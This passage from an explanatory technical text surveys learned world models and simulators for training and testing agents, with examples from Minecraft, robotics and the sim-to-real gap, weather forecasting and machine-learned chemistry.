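| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, after imagination training | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of imagination training. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 points and produced the first diamonds, in seven episodes out of 1,000. In episodes that reached an iron pickaxe, it cut the average time to get one from 17 to 13 minutes. It hardly changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe, which was already close to 90%.

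Starting imitation from the world model helped more than practising inside it. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe to 16.9%, from 0.6% with imitation from scratch. Some of that gain may come from additional recordings, since the world model learned from all the contractors' play, while the agent trained from scratch learned only from the parts relevant to the tasks.

VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, over 100 times as much play as Dreamer 4, yet it got no further than crafting sticks in about half its episodes. This comparison overstates the value of the world model, because Dreamer 4 also received a list of subtasks in the right order and VPT did not. Without the list, the agent that started from the world model and learned by imitation made a stone pickaxe in 38% of episodes and an iron one in 0.1%. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of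 about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. The human-written list connects these short stretches into a 20-minute plan.

Recordings of actions are much scarcer than ordinary videos, so Hafner and colleagues tested how much action data the world model needs. They trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only part of the footage. They measured how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, on a scale from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, it reached 53% on one measure of image accuracy and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%.

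In a further test, the model received actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. Its videos of the Nether and the End, two dimensions with different scenery and materials, had no actions attached, yet it reached 76% and 80% there. In an earlier trial, a model that had been given no videos of the Nether made poor predictions when it started there. The model could apply what it had learned about the controls to a new place, but it needed videos of that place.

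The world model can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, less than a hundredth of the time it takes to reach a diamond. A player who looks away for longer may find the landscape changed, and items in the inventory sometimes turn into others. Replacing the game with the model also takes substantial computing power. On one H100, a powerful AI processor, the model generates 21 frames a second, about the speed at which Minecraft itself runs.

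Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4's world model with other interactive video models, which generate a game's images in response to a player's commands. A person tried to complete 16 Minecraft tasks inside each model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model, five in the larger version of Oasis, and none in Lucid. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built. It seems to have learned the usual appearance of Minecraft buildings better than the effect of placing a block. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a much wider range of scenes, but it could not be tested this way because it accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" command.

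### Whether robot world models follow actions

A similar error is more serious in robotics. Most recordings of robots show skilled demonstrations, so a world model can learn that a gripper reaching for a cup usually gets there, and show it doing so even when the command would make it miss. Training a policy in such a model rewards bad actions.

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six world models trained on expert demonstrations. They gave each model a starting image and a sequence of actions, then compared the video it generated with the result of the same actions in RoboTwin, a physics simulator. Besides the experts' own actions, the 1,750 tests included slightly altered actions, expert actions from a different starting position, actions chosen by a trained policy, and arbitrary feasible movements.

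All six models did worse on actions the experts had not taken. The average error in the gripper's path, which also counts wrong rotation, rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cm. The share of videos with visible faults, such as a blurred or vanishing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Either measure alone would have missed some failures, because many wrong movements looked plausible.

Chen and colleagues then built WorldSync, a world model trained on a much wider range of actions, with two additional training goals. One trains the model to predict where the arm will go. The other trains it to reproduce the difference in outcome between two recordings that start from the same scene but continue with different actions. In a test on ten tasks, the wider range of actions cut the path error from 3.1 to 2.0 cm, and the two training goals cut it further to 1.4 cm. Most of the improvement therefore came from more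 varied training data.

In the full comparison, WorldSync had the best combined score for movement and image quality. A version of Nvidia's Cosmos model trained on the same wider range of actions strayed less from the correct path (1.3 cm against 1.8 cm), but 11% of its videos had visible faults, compared with 2% for WorldSync.

Objects are harder to predict than the robot's own arm. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 30,110 hours of recordings from 22 kinds of robot. On a test of whether objects respond correctly when a robot pushes, pulls, rotates, shakes or drops them, PrimeSim scored 37 out of 100, and the five other models scored 25 or lower. Its predictions of cloth folding in an unfamiliar setting also drifted from the commanded actions once contact became complicated. Brief further training on recordings from the new setting removed most of this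 error.

### Testing policies inside a world model

Testing several robot policies on real robots to find out which works best is slow. A world model can rank them usefully even if it gets many details wrong, provided its errors affect all the policies about equally.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, used a learned world model to test eight policies that people had already compared on real robots in the RoboArena benchmark. They started each simulated trial from the first images of a real one and let the policy act inside the world model for 30 seconds. A language model, GPT-4o, then scored the video from 0 to 5. It could give partial credit for progress made before the world model introduced a fault, such as making an object disappear.

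Across the eight policies, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The 4,186 trials took 100 hours of processor time. They would have taken about 35 hours on a single real robot, plus time for people to put the objects back after each trial. The correlation was weaker with fewer trials, so a developer needs a wide range of tasks and settings even when each trial is easy to run.

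A correlation shows whether a world model ranks policies correctly, but the model's predicted success rates can still be wrong. Davies and colleagues also checked the success rates, but against a hand-built physics simulator instead of real robots. PrimeSim ranked eight policies correctly, and its estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A simpler world model underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Errors on the best policies are a particular problem because developers mostly need to choose between good policies.

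The policies in both studies were trained outside the world models used to evaluate them, so they could not have adapted to errors in those models. A policy trained inside a world model may score well there by exploiting such errors, as in the Doom experiment. A developer who uses the same model for training and testing would still need real trials to check whether the score reflects real performance.

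### How much practice in a robot world model adds

Davies and colleagues also used PrimeSim to train a policy. After 200 rounds of updates, the policy's success rate in the physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so the gap stayed small, and there was no sign that the policy was exploiting errors in the model. Longer training would be a harder test because it gives the policy more chances to find such errors.

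Chen and colleagues compared policies trained in WorldSync with policies trained in Ctrl-World, an earlier world model that had been trained only on expert demonstrations. The policies started out the same and had equal amounts of real interaction, simulated practice and training. Each figure below comes from 25 trials on a real robot.

| Task | Before | After practice in Ctrl-World | After practice in WorldSync |
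| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing and sealing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Putting pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |
| All four tasks | 59% | 61% | 78% |

With 25 trials per task, the difference on any one task could easily be luck. Over all 100 trials the gap is 17 points, more than two and a half standard errors, so WorldSync was very probably better for training policies. That fits the idea that policies improve more in models that follow actions. But WorldSync also had more varied training data, and Chen and colleagues did not train policies in a version of Ctrl-World with the same data, so the data may explain part of the benefit.

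Simulated practice also needed heavy filtering. For a simulated bin-emptying task, Chen and colleagues used WorldSync to generate 3,000 practice runs per round. They discarded runs that made too little progress or did not match the commanded actions, which left 553 in the first round and 365 in the second.

In the Minecraft and PrimeSim experiments, imitating thousands of hours of recordings produced a fairly competent policy, and practice in the learned model then added about 12 percentage points. AlphaZero needed no recordings. Its simulator is correct in every position, so it stays accurate however much the policy changes. A learned model is reliable only in situations similar to its recordings, which is why Dreamer 4's training penalises large departures from the imitation policy and why the Atari agents keep returning to the real game.

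Extending a robot's recordings means observing what happens after clumsy and mistaken actions, which can be slow and may damage the robot. WorldSync mostly avoided this by generating those outcomes in RoboTwin, a simulator whose physics people wrote by hand.

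## Trials on physical robots of policies trained in simulation

Engineers write most robot simulators by hand from the laws of mechanics, whereas Dreamer trains in learned world models. The laws are accurate, but a simulated room still differs from a real one in many ways. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) call these differences the reality gap. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's average score in the simulator and on the robot. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy does not depend on anything the simulator gets wrong.

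### What robot simulators get wrong

The table groups the main differences that Aljalbout and colleagues list.

| Part of the gap | In the real world | In a typical simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact and friction | Surfaces deform, stick, slip and separate, and friction changes with speed | Bodies are rigid, and they touch at points or through stiff springs |
| Motors and delays | Motors respond late, gears have some play, and a draining battery reduces the force the motors can deliver | Motors produce the commanded force at once |
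| Sensing | Errors depend on distance, surface, temperature and movement | Errors are random noise of a fixed size |
| Rendering | Lenses flare, and images blur or distort when the camera moves | Images are clean and come from an ideal camera |
| Missing objects and events | Parts wear out, people behave unpredictably, and messages between computers get lost | None of this happens |

Contact is especially hard to simulate. *Fifty Failures a Day* gives the example of five fingertips around a jam jar. Each fingertip may be sticking, slipping, rolling or letting go, which makes 1,024 combinations, each with different equations. A 1991 proof showed that finding the right combination is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Physics engines therefore approximate. MuJoCo, a widely used one, lets objects sink slightly into each other and pushes them apart like stiff springs.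 The effect is hard to see, but a policy that practises millions of times can learn to rely on these approximations, which is another case of model exploitation.

More computation can reduce some of these errors. For example, a simulator that takes smaller time steps follows the equations of motion more closely. But computation alone can't determine how slippery a particular jar is or whether there is a glass wall in the corridor.

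Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to search a university floor for objects such as a fridge. In two trials, the operator had to stop Spot from walking into a glass wall that it had not detected. Blur from the robot's movement also made it miss large objects such as bins until Chua and colleagues lowered the program's confidence threshold. Spot found its target in 30 of 66 trials (45%), compared with 53.9% for the same method in simulated homes. The buildings and targets were different, and the standard error of the 45% figure is about six points, so the trials are better evidence of the causes of failure than of the size of the gap.

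### Four ways to deal with a wrong simulator

Suppose a robot has to shove a block so that it slides and stops at a mark. A block that starts at speed *v* slides *v*²/(2μ*g*), where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In the simulator μ is 0.4, so a shove at 1 metre per second moves the block 12.7 cm. If μ is 0.3 on the real table, the same shove moves it 17.0 cm, an error that more practice in the simulator would not correct.

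**System identification** means fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real machine.

1. Move the real robot and record both the commands and the resulting motion.
2. Give the simulated robot the same commands.
3. Adjust the simulator's parameters until its motion matches the recording.
4. Check the match on recordings that played no part in the fitting.

One measured slide of 17.0 cm is enough to show that μ is 0.3. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a fuller calibration, of a simulated two-armed robot. The company took movements recorded while people operated the real arms, replayed them in simulation, and tuned two settings of the arm controller until the simulated grippers followed the real paths to within millimetres. It notes that the best settings for matching these paths may not be the best for handling objects, which also involves impacts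 and forces that nobody measured.

Fitting parameters does not help much if the simulator's equations are wrong, for instance if they treat a soft object as rigid. Engineers can then train a network to predict the remaining difference between the simulator and the recordings. Aljalbout and colleagues cite one such network, which corrects the simulated air forces on fast-flying drones. Drones that learned to race in simulation have beaten human champions.

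**Domain randomisation** trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, with parameters such as friction, mass, delay and lighting drawn at random for each episode. Training favours the policy with the best average result across all the versions, so it can't depend on any single value. If μ varies between 0.3 and 0.5, a block shoved at 1 metre per second stops anywhere from 10.2 to 17.0 cm away. Pushing the block slowly all the way to the mark works at any of these values. The method requires a range for μ instead of an exact measurement, but somebody still has to think of varying friction and choose a range that includes the real value. A range that is too wide makes the task harder than it really is, as too much randomness did in the learned model of Doom.

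In **adaptation**, the robot measures properties such as friction while it works. When it pushes an object across a table, the first push shows how slippery the table is, and the robot can adjust the next push to match. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* (2026) explains rapid motor adaptation, a version for walking robots.

1. In simulation, train a "teacher" policy that receives facts a real robot could not know directly, such as the friction of the ground. A network condenses these facts into a short list of numbers.
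2. Train a second network to estimate those numbers from the robot's recent joint angles and movements.
3. On the real robot, give the policy these estimates in place of the true numbers.

The policy is trained entirely in simulation, but the robot senses the actual ground as it walks. This works if the ground resembles some combination of simulated conditions and the robot can take its first few steps without falling.

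In **co-training**, developers train a policy on a small set of real demonstrations and a much larger set generated in simulation, in proportions that they tune. The simulated data add variety, and the real data show how the cameras and motors behave. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding simulated data improved performance on real robots by 38% on average. The method requires existing recordings of the task, or one like it, on a real robot.

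These methods can be combined, but none removes the need for real trials. The general recipe from Aljalbout and colleagues ends with testing the policy on the robot, adjusting the simulator and training again.

### Why walking transferred before handling objects

In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich used simulation to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk. The motors were the hardest part to model, so the team recorded less than four minutes of real motor movements and used them to train a small network to predict the force each motor would produce. With this network in the simulator, the policy worked on the real robot and beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%.

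In 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience and a method called automatic domain randomisation. Training started in a single version of the simulator. Whenever the policy did well at the edge of a parameter's range, the program widened that range, and it narrowed the range when the policy did badly there. The hand could cope with disturbances absent from its training, such as a rubber glove or a push from a toy giraffe. But it solved a thoroughly scrambled cube in only two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. A conventional program had worked out which faces to turn, so the failures came from handling the cube.

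In his 2021 essay *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, the roboticist Eric Jang notes that researchers relied heavily on simulation for both four-legged robots and five-fingered hands. Walking was well ahead of hand use by then, but not because hands lacked simulated practice. In *Deployment Ready RL*, Morgenstein describes four-legged robots that learned entirely in simulation and can do things researchers had thought impossible.

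Several differences probably explain this. A walking robot touches one large surface with a few feet, briefly and in a repeating pattern, while a hand keeps several fingers on an object and constantly changes its grip. If a foot slips a little, the next step can correct it, but a dropped cup ends the trial. Simulating walking also mostly requires facts about the robot itself, which engineers can measure once. The ground varies, but its slopes, bumps and friction are easy to randomise. Each new object a hand picks up, however, has its own shape, weight and friction.

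Vision adds a further difficulty because simulated images differ from real camera images. Early walking policies could avoid this problem completely by using only joint angles and motion sensors, but a robot that tidies a table has to find the objects in camera images.

### A reasoning model that practised only in simulation

Language models offer a different starting point because they have already learned about objects from text and photographs. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters that can read images. In each round, the model receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in words, and writes how far the gripper should move and turn. The robot's software carries out the movement, and the model then sees the result. The model trained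 without demonstrations, earning a reward of 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 otherwise.

The training compared eight attempts at each task, so the model learned nothing from a task when all eight failed. The original model succeeded about 2% of the time on the easier tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a single robot arm, but only 0.4% on the longest ones. Tang and colleagues therefore left the longest tasks out at first. After practising the easier tasks, the model could already do 39% of the long ones, and the researchers then added those to the training.

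The model then trained on two tasks in another simulator, RoboDojo, which has a two-armed robot. One task was to pick up a named object, and the other was to push three blocks into a straight row with a set square. The physical test used similar tasks on a different two-armed robot, YAM, which appeared in neither simulator.

| Stage of training | LIBERO (simulated) | Picking up (simulated) | Aligning blocks (simulated) | Picking up (real) | Aligning blocks (real) |
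| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.6% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| After LIBERO | 74.4% | 39.9% | 17.0% | 6 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| After LIBERO and RoboDojo | Not reported | 71.2% | 78.8% | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 |

The final model succeeded in 18 of the 30 real trials (60%), while the original model succeeded in none. With so few trials, the final model's true success rate on these tasks could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. The model that scored 74.4% on LIBERO succeeded in only 7 trials, so most of the final model's successes depended on practising simulated versions of the test tasks.

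The final model's skills are still narrow. Across all 42 RoboDojo tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 540 simulated episodes, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. In more than two thirds of the episodes, it filled its context (the text and images it can take into account at once) before finishing. On the real robot, it failed 12 times, six of them because it ran out of the 25 permitted rounds. It also knocked over an air pump in both attempts, as the two earlier versions had.

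The simulated practice comprised about 350,000 episodes of roughly 20 rounds each, not counting groups discarded during training because all eight attempts had the same result. Each round takes about 4.3 seconds of reasoning on a fast processor. On a single real robot, the reasoning alone would therefore take about 11 months, and someone would have to put the objects back after every attempt.

The practice in simulation built on pretraining, which had drawn on an enormous record of human observation. Pretraining supplied the first few successes, without which the model would have learned nothing from the reward. It probably also narrowed the rendering gap, since the model had seen real photographs before it saw a simulated kitchen. In a separate demonstration, the final model had to test whether a solution was alkaline, and it chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol, which it could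 not have learned to do from the simulators. Lengthy reasoning also mattered. When Tang and colleagues cut the reasoning to about a quarter of its length, the success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. They did not train a model without pretraining for comparison, so the contributions of pretraining and practice can't be separated, but the original model's 30 failures show that pretraining alone was not enough.

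The model chose only where the gripper should go. The robot's own controller worked out the joint angles, drove the motors and brought the arm to rest before the next round, so motor delays, one of the main parts of the reality gap, hardly mattered. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend slow movements to reduce the effect of such delays. The same arrangement would not work for catching a ball. The instructions also described the YAM robot's coordinates, cameras and grippers, so the model did not have to infer how the new robot worked.

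In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) also started from a pretrained network, but theirs had learned from videos. A world-action model predicts the next camera images together with the robot's next actions. A motion planner produced about 800 simulated demonstrations of each of four tasks, with random textures, lighting, camera positions and object positions. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials at lifting a banana, 5 of 10 at lifting a brick, 2 of 10 at opening a drawer, and 2 of 10 at putting a strawberry into a bowl.

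The policy trained in simulation had an average success rate of 35%. A policy of a different design averaged 25% after training on 50 real demonstrations per task, and 5% after training on 10. With 40 trials per policy, the difference between 35% and 25% could easily be due to chance, and the difference in design also complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues credit the video pretraining, the randomisation and the joint prediction of images and actions, but they did not test these separately.

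### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

A hand-written simulator, like a learned world model, may rank policies correctly despite its errors. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested this with the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok built a simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings, then ran five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects in the simulation and on the real arm. Four had learned from simulated demonstrations. The fifth, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, moved the arm by writing code and left the grasping to one of the other four, Galaxea 0.5. None had been trained on real data from this setup.

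| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, using Galaxea 0.5 to grasp objects | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The policies are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only one time in 120. But the bottom three policies had 11, 8 and 7 real successes, so a few different outcomes could have changed their order. The clearest result is that the simulation separated the top two from the rest.

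The simulated success rates were 9 to 31 points too high, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulation. Weighing the bin and measuring the objects would have revealed both errors, and correcting them might have removed much of the gap.

X Square Robot did the reverse, training a policy only on real data and then comparing its success on eight tasks in reality and in X2Real, the company's simulator. For five general tasks, such as putting blocks on matching colours, the success rates had a correlation of 0.96. Adding three precision tasks lowered it to 0.74. With so few tasks, the true correlation could, by a standard approximation, be as low as about 0.5 for the five tasks and close to zero for all eight. These correlations also measure how well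 the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for one policy, but a developer choosing between policies needs to know how well a simulator predicts which policies are better, as Hickok's test measures.

One of the precision tasks was to put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. The policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in the simulator. Its first attempt in the simulator usually failed, and the legs of the glasses could then fold, which left the policy in a situation it had not learned to handle. On an easier task, putting a spoon in a bowl, it succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in the simulator. These rates understate the difference in performance, because the policy typically picked up the real spoon on the first try but needed about ten tries for the simulated one.

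The policies trained in simulation and the policy trained on real data all did worse in the other setting, because each had adapted to details of the setting where it learned. A simulator's errors therefore do not simply make tasks easier or harder.

A simulator that matches real trials well in one study may not do so in the next. The simulator SIMPLER had ranked policies well in earlier work, but Hickok cites a later study of five policies, three simulators and 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one. A developer who changes the robot, the objects or the room has to check the simulator again.

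### Collecting real data or building better simulators

Robot developers have no equivalent of the web text that trained language models. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the usual substitute, teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while a computer records it. The recordings match what the robot can do, and they come from real contacts, motors and cameras, so there is no reality gap. But each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. The operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

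A robot can also collect data by itself. USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* argues that robots have to do this during deployment, because small changes in the surroundings can make even the best policies fail and people can't record new demonstrations for every home or factory. *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot maker Humanoid, reports that the company's robots improve predictably with more training time on real machines. If that holds widely, the amount of real practice will depend mainly on cost.

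Simulation can turn a few human demonstrations into many training examples. *ScheduleGen* (Jawale, Pleines and colleagues, 2026) took a few demonstrations for robots with two or more arms, adapted them to new arrangements of objects, and checked in simulation which versions succeeded. Policies trained on these versions succeeded 50% to 80% of the time on eight variants of real tasks. In simulation, robots can also make dangerous mistakes without causing harm, and researchers can repeat a test exactly without resetting the scene by hand.

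Building the simulation also requires observation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs real scenes as simulations, then varies them. The company, which has an obvious interest in the method, acknowledges that the shape, weight and friction of objects may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways simple models don't capture. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models, learning first by imitating people and then by practising in simulations built from real scenes. Tang and colleagues' results fit this forecast fairly well, although their simulated scenes were not copies of the test room.

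Simulators seem most useful for long practice in situations whose physics engineers already know how to model, while real recordings seem more useful where contact is complicated or where nobody knows what the simulator has left out. The right balance also depends on how much measuring one robot or object helps with the next. Motor recordings from one ANYmal can be used for a whole fleet of identical robots, but measuring the friction of one jar does little to predict the friction of the next.

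Testing takes many real trials too. Telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes about 200 trials of each, by the two-standard-error criterion used for the loaded die. At five minutes a trial, the 400 trials take 33 hours of robot time. Tang, Wang and Hickok had 30 to 45 trials per policy, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Developers can run thousands of trials in a simulator to choose the two or three most promising policies, then test only those on the robot.

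## Observation of working systems in weather, chemistry, biology and driving

Robot trials usually number in the dozens, whereas weather services issue forecasts several times a day and driverless taxis cover millions of miles. Weather, chemistry, biology and driving have longer records than robotics, but each lacks something different that chess has. Meteorologists know the laws of the atmosphere but not its exact present state. Chemists know the equations for molecules, but solving them exactly takes too much computation. Biologists have no usable exact rules for a cell, and a driving program can't generate the behavior of the other people on the road.

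### Estimating the present state of the atmosphere

Conventional weather models solve the equations of air movement and heat on a global grid. They need starting values for wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every grid point, but no network of instruments measures all of them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day. About 60 million of these, mostly from satellites, are available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast*.

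A short forecast from the previous starting state fills the gaps. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* explains that this forecast already contains information from earlier observations, so the centre only has to adjust it slightly to match the new ones. This merging is called data assimilation. In its simplest form it is a weighted average, with weights that depend on the typical error of each source, as ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes. Suppose the forecast for a town is 20°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The best estimate is the temperature *x* that minimises

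(x − 20)²/1² + (x − 22)²/2².

This gives 20.4°C, with a typical error of 0.9 degrees, which is better than either source alone.

ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, minimises a sum like this for the whole atmosphere at once. It runs the weather model forward from a trial starting state, compares the result with each measurement at the time it was taken, adjusts the starting state and repeats. A wind reading taken at 2 a.m. can therefore correct the estimated pressure at midnight in a place with no instruments. ECMWF starts computing the midnight state at about 4 a.m. and needs about an hour. By then the newest observations are two hours old.

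The remaining errors grow during the forecast, as they do in pinball. If an error doubled every two days, halving it at the start would extend a useful forecast by two days. But errors in small features, such as a single thunderstorm, double within hours and then spread to larger ones, so each further improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by less. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used this reasoning to estimate that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after two or three weeks.

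Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. More computing power allows a larger ensemble, which gives better estimates of the chances of rare outcomes. A scenario with a 1% probability appears at least once in only 39% of 50-member ensembles, but in almost all 1,000-member ones. Extra members don't correct an error that all the members share, just as extra simulated games don't in the die bet.

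### What a learned weather model took from the records

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) introduces a forecasting model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the training used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, at six-hour intervals from 1979 to early 2018, or about 57,000 snapshots of the globe. The model takes the two latest states, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this 60 times to produce a 15-day forecast. A random input makes each run different. One run takes about a minute on a specialised chip.

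The network was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF built by data assimilation, using a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. It therefore learned from decades of measurements and physics calculations, and it still needs ECMWF's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere to start each forecast. Michigan Public (2025) describes such models as knowing nothing about physics and relying on history instead, which is true of the network's design but not of its training data.

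For cyclones in 2023 and 2024, the network's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. For general weather in 2023, it was ahead of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by an average of 26 hours. Both systems start from ECMWF's analysis of the same kinds of observations, so the gain probably came from a better rule for predicting what happens next. The network learned that rule by using computation to get more out of archived observations.

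Forecasting storm strength required additional records. The strongest winds of a cyclone blow in a narrow ring, and a global grid is too coarse to show them. A model that estimates a storm's strength from the gridded winds therefore underestimates it. Alet and colleagues trained their network to predict position and strength directly from experts' records of past storms, which made its strength forecasts systematically better. Training on those records improved the predicted tracks only slightly, and only beyond five days. ECMWF's own AI model, which lacked such a correction, predicted tracks well in 2025, but Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that its strength forecasts were worse than historical averages. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) introduced a fix in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.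 Lowry reports that it cut the error to a third when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the DeepMind paper was concerned that the network might apply patterns from well-observed storms where they do not hold, because records are better in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific than in the Indian Ocean. The referee also thought it unlikely that the model had reached the limit of what is predictable.

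### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Forecasting live storms is a harder test than forecasting past ones, because the system has to locate each storm from the reports available at the time. In the historical tests, Alet and colleagues used records that experts had revised after the season. Google DeepMind began publishing live forecasts in June 2025. Over the 2025 Atlantic season, its model had a lower average track error than the other common models and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, according to figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief there, gave to Michigan Public.

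According to CIRA, a Colorado research institute, the center's Atlantic track forecasts beat its 2020–2024 average at every range, but its strength forecasts were less accurate in a season with three Category 5 hurricanes. Google DeepMind says its model helped the center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

Lowry reports Franklin's figures for 2026 up to September 6, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model again had the lowest track error, up to 30% below that of the official forecast at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, a method that blends several models and corrects their biases as the season's observations come in.

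In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models had first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is weak evidence, but this result fits the season's averages.

Human forecasters see the model's output but still do worse than the model, partly by choice. Lowry explains that the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because evacuations are costly and models can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours. DeepMind's model swung this way with Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii, although its track errors were still the lowest. Dan Brown, who heads the center's hurricane operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists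 examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm's track forecast doesn't do.

### Replacing costly chemistry calculations

The Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, determines how electrons arrange themselves around atomic nuclei, and so how a molecule holds together and reacts. Exact solutions quickly become impractical to compute as molecules get larger. With a modest standard set of orbitals (the regions electrons can occupy), an exact calculation must combine about 1.8 billion arrangements of electrons for water and about 10⁴⁵ for benzene, which has 12 atoms.

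Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory (DFT) uses the overall density of the electrons and an approximate formula for how they affect each other. The computation it requires grows roughly with the cube of a molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by about eight. Coupled cluster theory is more accurate, but its computation grows with the seventh power of the size, so doubling the size multiplies it by 128.

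In 2025, Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several partners released Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations. It covers 83 elements and molecules of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours, or roughly 60 per calculation. Each one gives a molecule's energy and the force on every atom in one arrangement. A neural network trained on them can predict energies and forces for new arrangements.

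Berkeley Lab says such networks can match DFT's quality about 10,000 times faster. Simulating a nanosecond of molecular motion in one-femtosecond steps requires calculating the forces a million times. At OMol25's average of 60 processor-hours per calculation, that would take 60 million processor-hours with DFT, but about 6,000 with a network 10,000 times as fast. The training data was calculated from the equations, so producing it required no chemical experiments.

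However, a network that imitates DFT also reproduces DFT's errors. Good DFT methods are often wrong by one or two kilocalories per mole for reaction barriers (the energy molecules need to react). Reaction rates depend exponentially on this energy, so at room temperature an error of one kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of two changes it about 29-fold. Removing this error requires a more accurate method, which takes much more computation per molecule, rather than more DFT calculations.

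Researchers at the chemistry software company Rowan compared the predictions of three networks trained on OMol25 with laboratory measurements of how readily molecules accept an electron in solution. For compounds without metals, the networks' average errors ranged from 0.26 to 0.5 volts, compared with 0.26 volts for a fast DFT method. For compounds with metals, all three networks were more accurate than that method. An error of 0.26 volts changes the predicted balance between reactants and products by a factor of about 25,000. Part of the error probably comes from the separate, approximate correction the researchers used for the solvent.

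Measurements also have errors. Gregory Ross and colleagues found in 2023 that when different laboratories measure how strongly the same molecule binds to a protein, their results typically differ by nearly one kilocalorie per mole. A calculation with a similar error could replace some of those tests, but chemists would still need measurements to find out which kinds of molecules it predicts that accurately.

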